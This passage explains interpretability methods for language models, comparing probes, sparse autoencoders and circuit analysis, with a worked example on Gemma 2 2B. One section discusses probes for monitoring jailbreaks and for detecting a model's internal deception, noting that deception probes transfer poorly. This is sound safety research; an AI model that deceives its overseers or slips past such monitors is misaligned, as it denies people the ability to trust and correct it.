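A probe could show that the model's activations contain both the number it worked out itself and the number the tool returned, but not which one determines the answer. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each autoencoder-style feature contributes to a particular output. In the graph for this answer, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the model's own number contributed more.

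This explanation makes predictions that no probe score would support. Suppressing "ends in 91" should make the model more likely to report 492, while suppressing "ends in 92" should not stop it from reporting 491. A developer who wants to fix the behaviour could also use the graph as a reason to examine how the model weighs its own answer against a tool's result. However, each graph covers only one output on one prompt, so explaining the general behaviour requires many graphs.

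### Where to start

For a property you can name and label, the comparisons with autoencoders favour trying simple methods first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* argues that an interpretability method should be shown to work on a real task that is hard to fake, against alternatives developed with equal effort. The drop in the autoencoders' win rate from 19.6% to 8.7% shows how much a weak alternative can exaggerate a new method's advantage. The failures of simple methods are also easier to find, since refitting a probe on new examples takes little time.

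The case for continued mechanistic research is strongest where nobody can check a probe's labels. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes are reasonable for detecting jailbreaks and prohibited requests, because people can read the text and decide whether the probe was right. It argues that people can't identify internal deception from the output alone, so even evaluating a probe for it will require progress in mechanistic interpretability or behavioural tests. Deception probes transfer poorly between datasets, which supports this argument. When two probes disagree about whether a model is lying, higher accuracy on the old examples doesn't show which is right.

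Current mechanistic methods have produced no agreed account of how a model represents an intention to deceive. That is a reason to keep developing them, but not to delay monitoring for properties that people can already label. Where both approaches are possible, a probe, which takes little compute, can run now while slower mechanistic work tests whether it responds to the intended property.

### One property, three methods

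The property "starts with S" in Gemma 2 2B shows what each method provides. The labels come directly from each word's spelling. Chanin and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. Such a probe needs 2,304 multiplications per token, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and it gives a score for every word, including "short".

Google DeepMind had already trained and published the autoencoder, which had 16,384 units. Running unit 6510 alone takes as much computation as running a probe, while computing all the units takes about 38 million multiplications per token. Unit 6510 is a worse detector than the probe, but the full set also includes the unit for the word "short" and thousands for properties that nobody was looking for. For the letter L, another of these autoencoders had separate units for lower-case and capital letters, which a single probe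 for "starts with L" would have combined.

Setting unit 1085 to zero is a first step toward finding a circuit, since it shows which unit carries the letter for one word. A full account would also identify the components that write the letter into the activation, the attention heads that move it to the point where the model answers, and the way later layers turn it into "S". The model has 26 layers, so with a 20-token prompt, patching every combination of layer and token once takes 520 runs for each pair of prompts, or 52,000 for 100 pairs, not counting tests of individual heads.

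| Method | What it would deliver | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for "starts with S" on every word | Labels, then 2,304 multiplications per token |
| Autoencoder | A unit for most S words, with gaps, and units for many unnamed properties | Training the autoencoder or finding a published one, then interpreting its units |
| Circuit analysis | The steps by which the model names the letter, and predictions about interventions | Tens of thousands of runs and a researcher's time, for one kind of prompt |

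Chanin and colleagues used the probe in both of the other analyses. They identified unit 6510 as the unit most closely aligned with the probe, and they removed the probe direction from unit 1085 to show that it carried the letter. Without the probe, they would have had no independent way to notice that the autoencoder's "starts with S" unit had missed a word.
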